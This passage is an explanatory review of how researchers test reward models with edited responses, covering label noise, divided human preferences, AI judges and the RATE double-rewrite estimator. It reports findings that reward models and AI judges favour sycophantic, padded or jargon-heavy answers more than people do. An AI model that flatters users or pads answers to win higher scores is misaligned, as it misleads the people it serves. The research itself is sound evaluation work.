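In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to get human labels for this kind of edit. They studied five attributes that reward models may favour too much: length, structure (mainly the use of lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each attribute, they built 100 counterfactual pairs, each containing two versions of a response intended to differ only in that attribute. GPT-4o wrote all the versions, using a double-rewrite procedure to limit unintended differences.

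The questions varied with the attribute. Those for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The sycophancy questions expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The vagueness questions were about NLP research, where vagueness is clearly a flaw.

Three people judged each pair, choosing either version or a tie, and the majority decided. Crowd workers judged four attributes, and the researchers judged vagueness because those questions needed specialist knowledge.

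For pair $i$, let $\Delta s_i$ be the edited version's score minus the base version's, and let $h_i$ be 1 if the human majority preferred the edited version and 0 otherwise. The edited version is always the one with more of the attribute. The paper uses two measures:

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0], \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0] - h_i\big|$$

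Skew is how often the model prefers the version with more of the attribute. It should be close to the human rate, which doesn't have to be 50%. Miscalibration is how often the model and the human majority disagree, so "conflict" is a clearer name for it. By this definition, a tie counts against the edited version, so a model that scores the edited version slightly higher is in conflict with people who had no preference.

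Across four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the average conflict rate was 39.4%. It was lowest for structure, at about 15%, and exceeded 50% for vagueness and jargon. The models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people did so in 33.7%, which helps explain the conflict. Similarly, the models preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, while people did so in 20.9%.

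The 15% conflict between models and people over structure is weak evidence that the models can tell when a list suits the question. The models preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, and people did so at about the same rate. Two judges who each chose it 89.5% of the time, independently of each other, would conflict in $2 \times 0.895 \times 0.105$, or 19%, of pairs. The observed 15% therefore mostly shows that people and models both like structured answers.

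Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked at 2,500 examples from the training data shared by all four reward models. When only one response in a pair contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time, compared with 20.9% in the controlled pairs. In ordinary data, jargon may come with other qualities that people like. It may also suit the person asking, which is hard to tell from a one-sentence question.

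### How much conflict comes from noise

A majority of three is a small sample of opinion. Suppose that 60% of all people would prefer one version of a response. The probability that at least two of three randomly chosen people prefer it is

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648$$

A reward model that always matched the population's majority preference would therefore conflict with the recorded label 35.2% of the time. No model could do better on average without knowing which three people voted. This noise floor falls as agreement rises, to 21.6% when 70% of people agree, 10.4% at 80% and 2.8% at 90%. Adding voters lowers it slowly. With 25 voters and a 60–40 split, the floor is still about 15%.

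So an average conflict of 39.4% could come from models that are badly wrong or from models that are mostly right about divisive pairs. The paper's figures on voter agreement show which is more likely for each attribute. Its agreement rate counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, leaving out pairs with ties or three-way splits. If three voters each chose between the two responses at random, they would all agree a quarter of the time, so random voting would score $0.25 + 0.75 \times 2/3$, or 75%. Occasional votes for a tie would lower that slightly.

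The agreement rate is the share of votes that were unanimous. If opinion were split in the same proportion on every pair for an attribute, that share would determine the split and therefore the noise floor. The third column below gives the result of this rough calculation.

| Attribute | Agreement rate | Estimated noise floor | Reported conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 85.7% | 8% | over 50% |
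| Structure | 80.7% | 17% | about 15% |
| Jargon | 77.3% | 28% | over 50% |
| Sycophancy | 74.1% | near 50% | 40.6% |
| Length | 71.9% | near 50% | below 44% |

(The figure for length is the most that the average leaves room for, given the other four.)

Noise can't explain the vagueness result. Disagreement probably varies from pair to pair, which would raise the floor, but only to 29% even in the worst case, where some pairs are unanimous and the rest are coin flips. For jargon the worst case is 45%, closer to the reported conflict but still below it. The vagueness labels are the cleanest partly because they came from three researchers who shared an idea of a good answer. A broader group might have disagreed more.

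For length and sycophancy, the votes on individual pairs are hard to distinguish from coin flips. The estimated floors for these two attributes are probably too high, since the models' conflict rates were lower, but we still can't learn much about the models from a conflict rate of about 40% with labels like these. Averaged over the five attributes, the floor is probably between 25% and 31%, so much of the 39.4% may be noise.

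Skew is more robust because it doesn't depend on labelling any single pair correctly. The 26-point gap between models and people on length is too large to be explained by a few chance votes. The models seem to favor long answers more than people do, though we can't tell from the labels which long answers they overrate.

### What retraining changed

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the models. They took pairs from the original training data in which neither response had the unwanted attribute and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, keeping the original preference label. This avoids collecting new labels, because the rejected response was already worse and the edit should make it worse still.

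After further training on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per attribute, plus some ordinary examples for structure and jargon, average conflict fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between human and model skew fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Performance on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, almost didn't change.

The average combines quite different results:

| Attribute | Change in skew (points) | Change in conflict (points) | 95% interval for conflict |
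|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements on vagueness and jargon are clearly different from zero, and these are also the two attributes where noise could not explain the original conflict. On length, the models' overall rate moved much closer to the human rate, but their agreement with people on individual pairs barely improved. Either noisy labels or a model that had learned to mark down long answers indiscriminately would produce that pattern.

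The method assumes that the attribute is always a fault. That is reasonable for vagueness in answers to research questions, but not for structure, which people had preferred in roughly nine out of ten pairs. Training against structure pushed the models away from a preference they shared with people, and conflict rose slightly.

On sycophancy, people chose the more agreeable version about half the time, so a model that matched them would do the same. A developer might reasonably want less flattery than that, but then the correct label comes from the developer's policy rather than from a vote.

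### Disagreement that more votes won't remove

Collecting more votes and using the majority can correct for carelessness, but not all disagreement is carelessness. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined individual votes in two datasets of responses to mostly real user requests. In MultiPref, where four people compared each pair, people preferred opposite responses in 39% of pairs, not counting cases where all the preferences were slight. In HelpSteer2, where three to five people rated each response, the share was 24%. The public release of HelpSteer2 leaves out the items with the most disagreement, so test items drawn from it look less contested than the original requests were.

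The researchers read samples of the divided pairs and recorded why people might have disagreed. A pair could have several causes. These were the most common ones that appeared in both datasets:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
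| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

One person asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift and received two answers, one of 356 words and one of 53. Another person told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server. One response described the database in the first person, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. More annotators wouldn't settle which response the user wanted.

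Assigning the causes requires judgement, and the researchers agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Still, errors account for a minority of the cases.

In principle, Bradley-Terry training can represent a divided public. If a share $q$ of people prefer response A, and $d$ is A's score minus B's, the average loss is

$$-q \log \sigma(d) - (1 - q)\log\big(1 - \sigma(d)\big)$$

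This loss is smallest when $\sigma(d) = q$, so a 60–40 split should produce a difference of 0.41. Developers often replace the votes with the majority's choice, which sets $q$ to 1. The loss then keeps falling as the difference grows, so training treats a narrow majority the same as a unanimous one.

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on individual votes and on majorities. Using every vote made the models less confident overall, but no better at recognising divided pairs. The researchers measured this with the AUROC, here the probability that a model's score gap is smaller for a randomly chosen divided pair than for a randomly chosen agreed one, with chance at 0.5. Models trained on individual votes scored 0.44 and 0.49 on the two datasets, and those trained on majorities scored 0.46 and 0.48. Skywork's public 27-billion-parameter reward model scored 0.49 on MultiPref. It gave its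 preferred response an average probability of 0.84 when annotators agreed on a winner, and 0.76 even when most of them called the pair a tie.

A single score also can't show how much readers disagree. A difference of zero between two responses can mean that everyone finds them equally good, or that half the readers strongly prefer each one. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models that predict a distribution of rewards for each response. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and a large variance means that people judge the response very differently. This version predicted preferences as well as the ordinary models did and raised the AUROC to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. The gains are modest, but such a model would let a tester check whether turning a paragraph into a list changes the average opinion or only divides readers more.

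Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected far more votes per item. They chose 50 open-ended prompts and had 25 people rate each of 750 responses and compare each of 500 pairs, for 31,250 judgements in total. Opinion on the pairs was often widely spread, and for some it was close to evenly divided across all the available answers. (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute the paper's better-known claim that language models converge on the same few responses. Their criticism doesn't concern the human judgements.)

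With so many ratings, the average is a much better estimate of general opinion than a majority of three. The six reward models tested still matched it only loosely, with rank correlations from 0.08 to 0.46. All six correlations fell when the researchers kept only responses with similar ratings, and the best model's fell from 0.46 to 0.35.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues take the drop as evidence that reward models handle responses of similar quality poorly. Some drop would occur anyway, because removing the best and worst responses narrows the range of ratings, which lowers the correlation even if the model's errors stay the same size. A narrow range may also partly explain why they find lower correlations on divisive responses, whose average ratings tend to lie near the middle of the scale. It doesn't explain the low correlations on the full set.

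### Testing for ties directly

A benchmark can test cases where several answers are equally correct. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) does this with a set of 102 prompts called Ties. One is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and any number of wrong ones.

A model's result on this set combines two checks. All correct answers should score higher than all incorrect ones, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the spread among the correct answers. Suppose "red" scores 2.0, the lowest-scoring correct colour scores 1.2 and "brown" scores 0.9. The model passes the first check but fails the second, because the gap of 0.3 is smaller than the spread of 0.8. A policy trained on these scores would gain more by replacing the lowest-scoring correct colour with "red" than by replacing "brown" with that colour.

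A tester can therefore let the score move when an edit exchanges one good answer for another, as long as it moves less than it would for a real mistake. On Ties, 21 leading models, including language models used as judges, scored from 67 to 91 out of 100. The model with the best overall average scored 81. Training data seems to matter a lot. Reward models built on the same 7-billion-parameter language model scored 62 when trained on one preference dataset, 56 when trained on another, and 88 when trained on both.

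The rule works because correctness defines the group of good answers. The benchmark's designers avoided subjective preferences, and a request for advice has no comparable list of equally good replies. Evaluations built around a single winner also have trouble with ties. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a study of methods for judging responses, dropped the ties set because it didn't fit the evaluation format, and kept the other 1,763 cases.

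### Edits whose direction nobody disputes

Even people who disagree about lists and long answers agree that some edits make a free-form response worse. The templates of Sai and colleagues include two such edits: changing "Cameron is the director of Titanic" to "Kate is the director of Titanic", and changing a cricketer's birth year from 1990 to 1950. Deleting a closing bracket from a working program is another example. Several benchmarks rely on checkable errors of this kind.

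Such edits restore the direction of the label but don't establish how far the score should fall. A wrong birth year ruins a one-line answer about someone's age but may hardly matter in a long essay on their batting. Annotators can also miss an error or disagree about how serious it is, and in this way errors contributed to 14% and 24% of the pairs that divided annotators in the two datasets Zhang and colleagues studied. The tester knows the correct label because they made the edit, and should be wary of letting a quick vote overrule it.

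The larger limitation is that a reward model could pass every test that uses false dates or broken code and still overrate flattery, padding or needless lists. Those tests don't cover such traits, because facts don't determine how much of them a response should have.

### Letting an AI judge supply the label

Testers who can't afford 25 people per item often use a language model to choose the better response. A model is cheap enough to label every edit, can apply one criterion at a time and doesn't get tired. It is most useful where a standard already exists. For the factual questions in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had two language models judge each response's accuracy separately, kept a label only if the models agreed, and spot-checked the results. Requiring agreement removes many doubtful items but misses errors that both models make.

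The judge tends to pick a winner even when people disagree about which response is better. Zhang and colleagues applied a widely used judging prompt, which allows ties, to pairs with known human votes. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner in 73.1% of the pairs where people agreed and in 73.8% of those where they were divided. Even when most people had called the pair a tie, it picked a winner 42.6% of the time.

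The judge also favored certain kinds of responses. When people were divided between a response that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge preferred compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. For underspecified questions, responses that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for those that asked the user to clarify. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, three commercial models acting as judges preferred the more sycophantic response roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time.

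This changes the kind of error in the labels. Three human votes are noisy, but the noise averages out with more votes, whereas a judge's bias toward compliance or flattery remains however many times a tester repeats the question. The noise floor nearly disappears, so the test measures very precisely how well a reward model matches the judge.

The judge may also be no more accurate than the model under test. On the responses with 25 human ratings each, GPT-4o's overall ratings correlated at 0.43 with the human average, slightly below the best reward model's 0.46. Newer judges may well do better on this measure, but a more capable judge won't settle a question on which informed people disagree.

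An AI judge may also not be independent of the reward model being tested, because AI judges also label training data. One of the preference datasets that Malik and colleagues used to train reward models consists of 270,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4o. If a tester used GPT-4o to label edited responses, a reward model trained on that data could score well by reproducing GPT-4o's biases.

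## One edit changes many qualities at once

Even when everyone agrees which version of a response is better, a tester still has to know what the edit changed. Suppose the tester asks a language model to make an answer friendlier. The new version has a warmer opening, corrected spelling and one fewer caveat, and its score rises by 0.6. The tester can't attribute the whole rise to friendliness.

The corrected spelling and the lost caveat are off-target changes, which are changes to anything other than the attribute the tester meant to edit. A more careful rewriter could have avoided them, and a tester can partly correct for them. Other side effects are unavoidable. Making an answer longer means adding text, even if the new text only repeats what is already there. An answer can't become more helpful while its correctness, relevance and clarity all stay the same, because helpfulness largely consists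 of such qualities. In these cases no edit can change the attribute alone, so the question "what is the effect of this attribute?" has no single answer.

### Rewriting twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) offers a correction for the avoidable changes. Its method, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, estimates how much a reward model's score depends on an attribute such as length or sentiment.

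Let $W$ be 1 if a response has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. For a prompt $X$, let $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ be two versions of one response that are identical except for $W$. The average treatment effect is the average difference between their scores:

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big]$$

The term comes from research on treatments such as drugs. A patient either takes the drug or doesn't, so nobody sees both outcomes for the same patient. Similarly, a dataset of responses usually contains only one of the two versions of each response.

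The easiest substitute is to compare different responses. The naive estimator takes the average score of the $n_1$ responses that have the attribute and subtracts the average score of the $n_0$ that lack it:

$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\, w^i = 1} R(x^i, y^i) - \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\, w^i = 0} R(x^i, y^i)$$

If the negative reviews in a dataset also contain more typos than the positive ones, comparing the two groups mixes the effect of sentiment with the effect of typos. Collecting more data of the same kind won't separate these effects.

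A better substitute is to have a language model write the missing version. Let $\text{Re}(y, w)$ be the rewrite of response $y$ that sets the attribute to $w$. For a response that already has the attribute, the single-rewrite estimate is $R(x, y) - R(x, \text{Re}(y, 0))$. This holds the topic and most of the content steady, but the rewrite differs from the ideal version $y(w)$, which introduces an error:

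$$\epsilon_w = R(x, \text{Re}(y, w)) - R(x, y(w))$$

Nobody can measure this error directly, since that would require the ideal version. RATE instead puts a similar error on both sides of the comparison. The language model rewrites its own rewrite back to the original attribute, and the tester compares the two rewritten texts:

$$\delta = \begin{cases} R\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, 0), 1)\big) - R\big(x, \text{Re}(y, 0)\big) & \text{if } w = 1 \\ R\big(x, \text{Re}(y, 1)\big) - R\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, 1), 0)\big) & \text{if } w = 0 \end{cases}$$

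The RATE estimate is the average of $\delta$ over all the responses. In one example, the attribute is whether a film review starts with a vowel, which shouldn't affect a reward model's score. The researchers had scrambled some of the words in the original.

| Version | Opening | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "It wsa great" | yes | yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | "Great to see" | no | no | −5.6 |
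| Rewrite of the rewrite | "It was great" | yes | no | −5.6 |

With one rewrite, starting with a vowel appears to lower the review's score by 2.0 points, because $-7.6 - (-5.6) = -2.0$. With two rewrites, the apparent effect is $-5.6 - (-5.6) = 0$. GPT-4o, the rewriting model, had corrected the spelling without being asked, and only the second comparison has correct spelling in both texts.

### What has to be true for the errors to cancel

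Reber and colleagues divide a response into three parts. $W$ is the target attribute, $Z$ is everything that rewriting never changes, such as the topic, and $\xi$ is everything it might change by accident, such as the spelling. They make two assumptions.

- The accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o must be no more likely to fix typos when it makes a review positive than when it makes one negative.
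- The score is additive, so that $R = R_{W,Z} + R_\xi$. Clean spelling must be worth the same number of points whatever the values of $W$ and $Z$.

For a response that starts with the attribute, the expected difference between the two rewrites is

$$\big(R_{W,Z}(1, z) + \mathbb{E}[R_\xi]\big) - \big(R_{W,Z}(0, z) + \mathbb{E}[R_\xi]\big) = R_{W,Z}(1, z) - R_{W,Z}(0, z)$$

Additivity allows the split into two terms, and the assumption about direction makes the two $\mathbb{E}[R_\xi]$ terms equal, so they cancel and leave the effect of the attribute. The paper also proves that, for bounded scores and independently sampled responses, the estimate is correct on average and its typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Reber and colleagues present the assumptions as one set of conditions under which the method works, and don't claim that real reward models meet them exactly.

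Additivity is easy to violate. Suppose a reward model gives replies to a request for advice these scores:

| | Plain tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|
| With typos | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Without typos | 3.0 | 4.0 |

Suppose warmth raises the score of a clean reply but lowers the score of one full of typos. Suppose also that every original reply is plain and full of typos, and that the rewriter always fixes typos, whether it is adding or removing warmth. Making an original reply warmer without changing anything else would lower its score from 1.0 to 0.5, so the true effect is −0.5. The first rewrite is warm and clean and scores 4.0. The second rewrite removes the warmth, so it is plain and clean and scores 3.0. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an estimate of +3.0. RATE compares the two rewrites and gives +1.0, which is closer to the true effect but still has the wrong sign.

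The error comes from an interaction between warmth and spelling. Let $\xi$ be 1 for a clean reply and 0 for a sloppy one, and let the score be $a + bW + c\xi + dW\xi$, where the last term is the interaction. The effect of warmth is then $b + d\xi$, which depends on the spelling. In the table, $b = -0.5$ and $d = 1.5$. RATE is off by the full 1.5 because it measures the effect at $\xi = 1$, while all the originals have $\xi = 0$.

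RATE's estimate is still the right one for clean replies. A tester may prefer it to the effect on the original texts when predicting how a reward model will score the output of a policy that rarely misspells words.

### Tests with a known answer

To check whether the errors cancel in practice, Reber and colleagues built datasets where they knew roughly what the answer should be. In one, they added typos only to film reviews that started with a vowel. As they raised the share of misspelled words, the naive and single-rewrite estimates of the vowel's effect became more negative, while RATE's stayed near zero.

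The rewriter doesn't have to fix every typo for this to work. In one review, GPT-4o corrected the opening sentence but left the other typos, including "aMny ealry reviewers". The second rewrite also left them, so both versions contained the same remaining typos.

Another test replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier and measured how much length affected its output, which should be very little. The researchers took about 9,000 film reviews and varied the correlation between length and sentiment, from none up to a dataset in which every positive review was long and every negative one short. The naive estimate followed this artificial correlation. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards as the correlation grew stronger, while RATE's didn't.

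In a third test, they estimated the effect of helpfulness on a reward model's scores while making the helpful responses in the data increasingly complex. Nobody knew the true effect, but it should not have depended on the mix of responses. RATE's estimate stayed nearly constant, while the naive estimate rose.

These are good results, though the vowel test is a favourable case. Fixing typos has nothing to do with a review's first letter, so typo fixes were unlikely to be more common in one direction than in the other. When the instruction is to make an answer longer or more helpful, the rewriter could treat the two directions differently in many more ways.

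### How much of length bias remains

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to several leading open reward models. For length, complexity and helpfulness, the naive estimates were much larger than RATE's. The researchers suggest that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation. RATE also changed a comparison between two models, one built to correct biases in the other, including length bias. Under RATE, the newer model improved less on length than it had seemed to, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

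The explanation for the gap on length is plausible. Naturally long answers tend to contain more information, so a naive comparison attributes the effect of that information to length. GPT-4o was told to make an answer longer and change nothing else, so it could add little except extra wording.

However, a small average effect doesn't show that reward models judge length as people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues built their pairs with RATE's double rewriting and still found that reward models preferred the longer version far more often than people did. A model that scores padded responses only slightly higher on average still disagrees with most readers if they prefer responses without padding.

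### When the second rewrite can't restore the first

RATE also assumes that each rewrite gives the response the requested attribute. In one published example, a user asks for hit songs of the early 2000s in a numbered list, and the original response names five. When asked to make this response less helpful, GPT-4o replaced the list with the single line "Here are some songs from the 2000s." It then added a friendly "Of course!" when asked to make that line more helpful, but still didn't name any songs.

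The three versions scored 0.102, 0.059 and 0.068. (This reward model uses a much narrower scale than the one in the typo example.) The estimated effect of helpfulness is 0.043 with one rewrite and 0.009 with two. The smaller estimate comes from comparing two useless answers. The single-rewrite estimate is probably closer to the truth here, because the missing songs were most of what made the original helpful.

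This may not be rare. The paper includes eight randomly sampled rewrites for helpfulness, seven of which start from a helpful response. Across those seven, the average effect is 0.038 with one rewrite and almost exactly zero with two. In the most extreme case, the first rewrite reduced a summary of treatments for anxiety to "There are pills and talking", and the second asked the user for more details. The original scored 0.164, the first rewrite 0.047 and the second 0.040. Seven responses are far too few to estimate the overall effect, but they show how RATE can remove part of the effect it should be measuring, because deleting information is much easier than restoring it.

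The estimated effect of length can change sign depending on whether one rewrite or two are used. One answer, which explains why shaking your limbs after a stretch feels good, has about 70 words and scored 0.113. A longer rewrite of about 120 words scored 0.127, and a shortened version of that rewrite, with about 55 words, scored 0.138. The longer text seems better by 0.013 when compared with the original answer, but worse by 0.011 when compared with the shortened version.

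The original contains a leftover placeholder for a web link, which remained in the first rewrite but not the second. The second rewrite is also shorter than the original. Either change could have raised its score, and neither is present on both sides of the comparison. With RATE, such errors are only guaranteed to cancel on average over many responses, so a tester shouldn't use it to explain a single score.

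### Qualities that can't vary alone

A perfect rewriter would still need to know what "longer" means. He and colleagues give a useful set of examples, all built on one question about how accurate an updated model will be. The plain answer is "You can expect around 70% accuracy." Among the rewrites are several ways to lengthen it:

- repeating the same figure in other words
- restating the earlier accuracy of 68%, which the user had already mentioned
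- bringing up related measures such as precision and recall
- adding a range of confidence for the estimate.

Each of these answers is longer than the original and has something the others lack. A reward model might raise its score for the confidence range and lower it for the repetition. The average effect of length then depends on how often the rewriter chooses each method, which is a property of the rewriter, not the reward model.

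Helpfulness raises the same difficulty because it is made up of other qualities. A response can become more helpful by becoming more accurate, by addressing the question more directly or by including an example, and a reward model may score these changes very differently. Total cholesterol is similar, since it consists mostly of LDL and HDL. More LDL raises the risk of heart disease, while higher HDL tends to go with a lower risk, so what a rise in total cholesterol means for that risk depends on which kind has risen.

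One option is to accept that some attributes usually occur together. In *Text-Transport*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2023) distinguish two effects that an attribute of a text can have on its readers. The natural effect is the difference in readers' responses between texts that have the attribute and texts that lack it, when everything else differs as it usually does. The isolated effect is that difference when everything else has the same distribution in both groups. The researchers chose to estimate the natural effect because optimism nearly always comes with positive emotion, and they found it hard to say what the effect of optimism without positive emotion would mean.

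Comparing long answers with short ones, with any extra information included, measures how much better the long answers score in some collection of texts. That is useful to know, but for a reward model it is close to what the naive estimator measures.

The same researchers took up the isolated effect a year later. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, split a text $X$ into the attribute $a(X)$ and all the remaining language $a^c(X)$. With $Y$ as a reader's response, the isolated effect is

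$$\tau^* = \mathbb{E}_{a^c \sim P^*}\big[Y(1, a^c) - Y(0, a^c)\big]$$

where $P^*$ is the distribution of the remaining language, which the researcher has to choose. The choice can decide the answer. Suppose a joke adds 1 point to a casual reply and takes 2 points off a message of condolence. If 90% of the texts are casual, the isolated effect of humour is $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 2 = 0.7$. If half are casual, it is $0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 2 = -0.5$. Both figures are correct, each for its own mix of texts.

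The definition also requires overlap, $0 < P(a(X) = 1 \mid a^c(X)) < 1$, which means that the attribute can be present or absent whatever the rest of the text looks like. Helpfulness doesn't meet this condition if "the rest" includes correctness. When someone asks for 7 × 8 and the response gives 54, no wording will make the answer helpful, so there is no helpful version to compare it with.

Lin and colleagues consider overlap a reasonable assumption in practice, because any workable description of the rest of a text is incomplete. A description that omits correctness would allow helpfulness to vary again. But the estimated effect of helpfulness would then include the effect of correctness, which the description had left out. They derive a limit on this kind of bias:

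$$|\text{bias}|^2 \le \sigma^2 \nu^2 C_Y^2 C_D^2$$

Here $\sigma^2$ measures how badly the attribute and the description together predict the outcome. The second factor, $\nu^2$, becomes large when the description nearly determines whether the attribute is present. The two constants are the researcher's guesses about how much the omitted language matters. A fuller description usually lowers $\sigma^2$ and raises $\nu^2$. In a reward-model test, the more completely a tester holds the rest of a response fixed, the less helpfulness can vary.

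A narrower question avoids much of this. An editor can test whether adding a worked example raises the score, and separately whether repeating the answer does, and the results may differ without contradicting each other. Reber and colleagues make a similar point about instructions: asking a rewriter for a "more helpful" response requests a different edit than asking for one that is more helpful because it gives additional relevant information. A tester should therefore report the instruction with the estimate, since the instruction partly defines the attribute.

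### Comparing an edit with a paraphrase

Even a narrow edit has to use particular words, and those words can have their own effects. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) calls every such edit a compound treatment, because it combines the intended change with the wording used to make it. For example, an editor can change a patient's gender by swapping pronouns or by adding a line that states it. If a model responds differently to these two edits, "the effect of gender" isn't fully specified.

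To control for this, they also paraphrase the original text for each targeted edit, changing about the same share of its tokens but not its meaning. They attribute a change in the model's output to the target only if the targeted edit changes the output more than the paraphrase does.

One test used 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis. Swapping the gender changed 14.9% of the answers from a language model with 8 billion parameters, while paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%. That difference could easily be due to chance, but anyone who saw only the 14.9% might have reported a serious gender bias. A model with 70 billion parameters changed 7.4% of its answers after a gender swap and 6.0% after a paraphrase, a small but statistically significant difference.

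The control paraphrase has to change about as much text as the edit does. When Yang and colleagues had paraphrases change 60% of the tokens instead of 5%, the share of changed answers on one question rose from 6% to 14%. A paraphrase that changes much more text than the edit would therefore make the edit's effect look too small, and one that changes much less would make it look too large.

They then repeated part of an earlier study that had reported that language models' medical advice changes with patients' gender and writing style. They used 100 patient descriptions and four kinds of edit: swapping gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases and adding colourful language. With three yes-or-no questions, five measures of change and two models, this made 120 tests. Only five showed a significantly larger change than the paraphrases, and all five involved colourful language and the smaller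 model.

Repeating the same prompt would not have been a sufficient control. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 changed the output more than random variation between runs did, but 12 of those 14 were no longer significant when compared with paraphrases.

The 115 other tests could have missed real effects, because the sample was only 100 patients and the threshold for significance was strict. The tests also overlap heavily, since the five measures describe the same answers. On one question the smaller model answered yes for 99 of the 100 original descriptions, which left very little for an edit to change. Yang and colleagues also warn that some paraphrases probably alter the meaning slightly, which makes an edit's effect harder to distinguish from the control than it should be.

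The method can detect a real effect. Two other models classified 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses by profession. For the larger model, swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But changing a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which multiplies the odds by about 0.61. The log-odds varied so widely between biographies that a shift of this size seldom changed the answer.

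The deciding factor here was the direction of the change. A paraphrase may push answers in different directions, while a gender swap could push them all the same way, and both could change the same number of answers. The similar rates of 14.9% and 14.1% therefore don't rule out a consistent bias in the diagnoses, but they do show that the number of changed answers is poor evidence for one.

### What carries over to reward models

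These were all language models answering questions, not scoring responses. The argument about compound treatments applies equally to reward models, because an edited response also has to be put into particular words, but the numbers don't transfer. Developers usually build reward models from language models, so reward models are probably somewhat sensitive to mere rewording, but a tester would have to measure this for each one.

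The test is easier in some ways with a reward model. A typical reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so the tester doesn't have to account for variation between runs. The scores are also on a continuous scale, so the tester can record the size and direction of every change instead of counting flips.

Let $y$ be the original response, $y'$ the version with the targeted edit and $y''$ a paraphrase with about as many changed tokens. Subtracting the effect of the paraphrase from the effect of the edit gives

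$$\big(r(x, y') - r(x, y)\big) - \big(r(x, y'') - r(x, y)\big) = r(x, y') - r(x, y'')$$

The original's score cancels out, so the tester compares two texts that have both been through a rewriter, much as in RATE. Suppose edits that remove a useful explanation lower scores by 0.1 on average, while paraphrases raise them by 0.3 because the rewriter also polishes the prose. Subtracting the paraphrase change gives an estimated effect of −0.4 for the removal. Without the control, the tester would have reported −0.1.

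A paraphrase would have kept the list of songs, unlike rewriting twice, because it starts from the full original and not from a version that had already lost content. But a model may polish more when it paraphrases than when it follows a specific instruction, and then the effects of polishing won't cancel out. Using the same model for both should help, but it doesn't guarantee equal polish.

### Why a failed edit is hard to interpret

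Off-target changes matter even more when a tester uses edits to check an explanation, as He and colleagues do with the reasons their explainer proposes. Across three versions of the trained explainer and three reward models, adding the behaviour described in a reason raised the score in 53% to 65% of cases, and removing it lowered the score in 46% to 59%. Between 38% and 48% of the reasons passed both tests.

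If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the other, a quarter of reasons would pass. The results are clearly better than that, but some passes are probably luck.

It is tempting to conclude that the remaining 52% to 62% of the reasons were wrong. But the change in score has two parts:

$$\Delta r = \text{effect of the proposed behaviour} + \text{effect of everything else the edit changed}$$

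When an edit changes two qualities at once, the change in score measures only their combined effect. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 for ordered steps. An editor puts a recipe into steps but drops a useful warning about hot oil, which lowers the score by 0.8. The score falls by 0.3 overall, so the correct explanation that the model favors ordered steps fails the test. An incorrect explanation can pass just as easily. If an editor adds a friendly greeting that has no effect and also fixes a grammatical mistake worth 0.4, the score rises and the greeting appears to be the cause.

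A third possibility is that the effect of a quality depends on the content of the response. The reward model may give a higher score to ordered steps in a recipe but not in a message of sympathy, so the reason could hold for the original pair and fail for a response where ordered steps don't suit the content.

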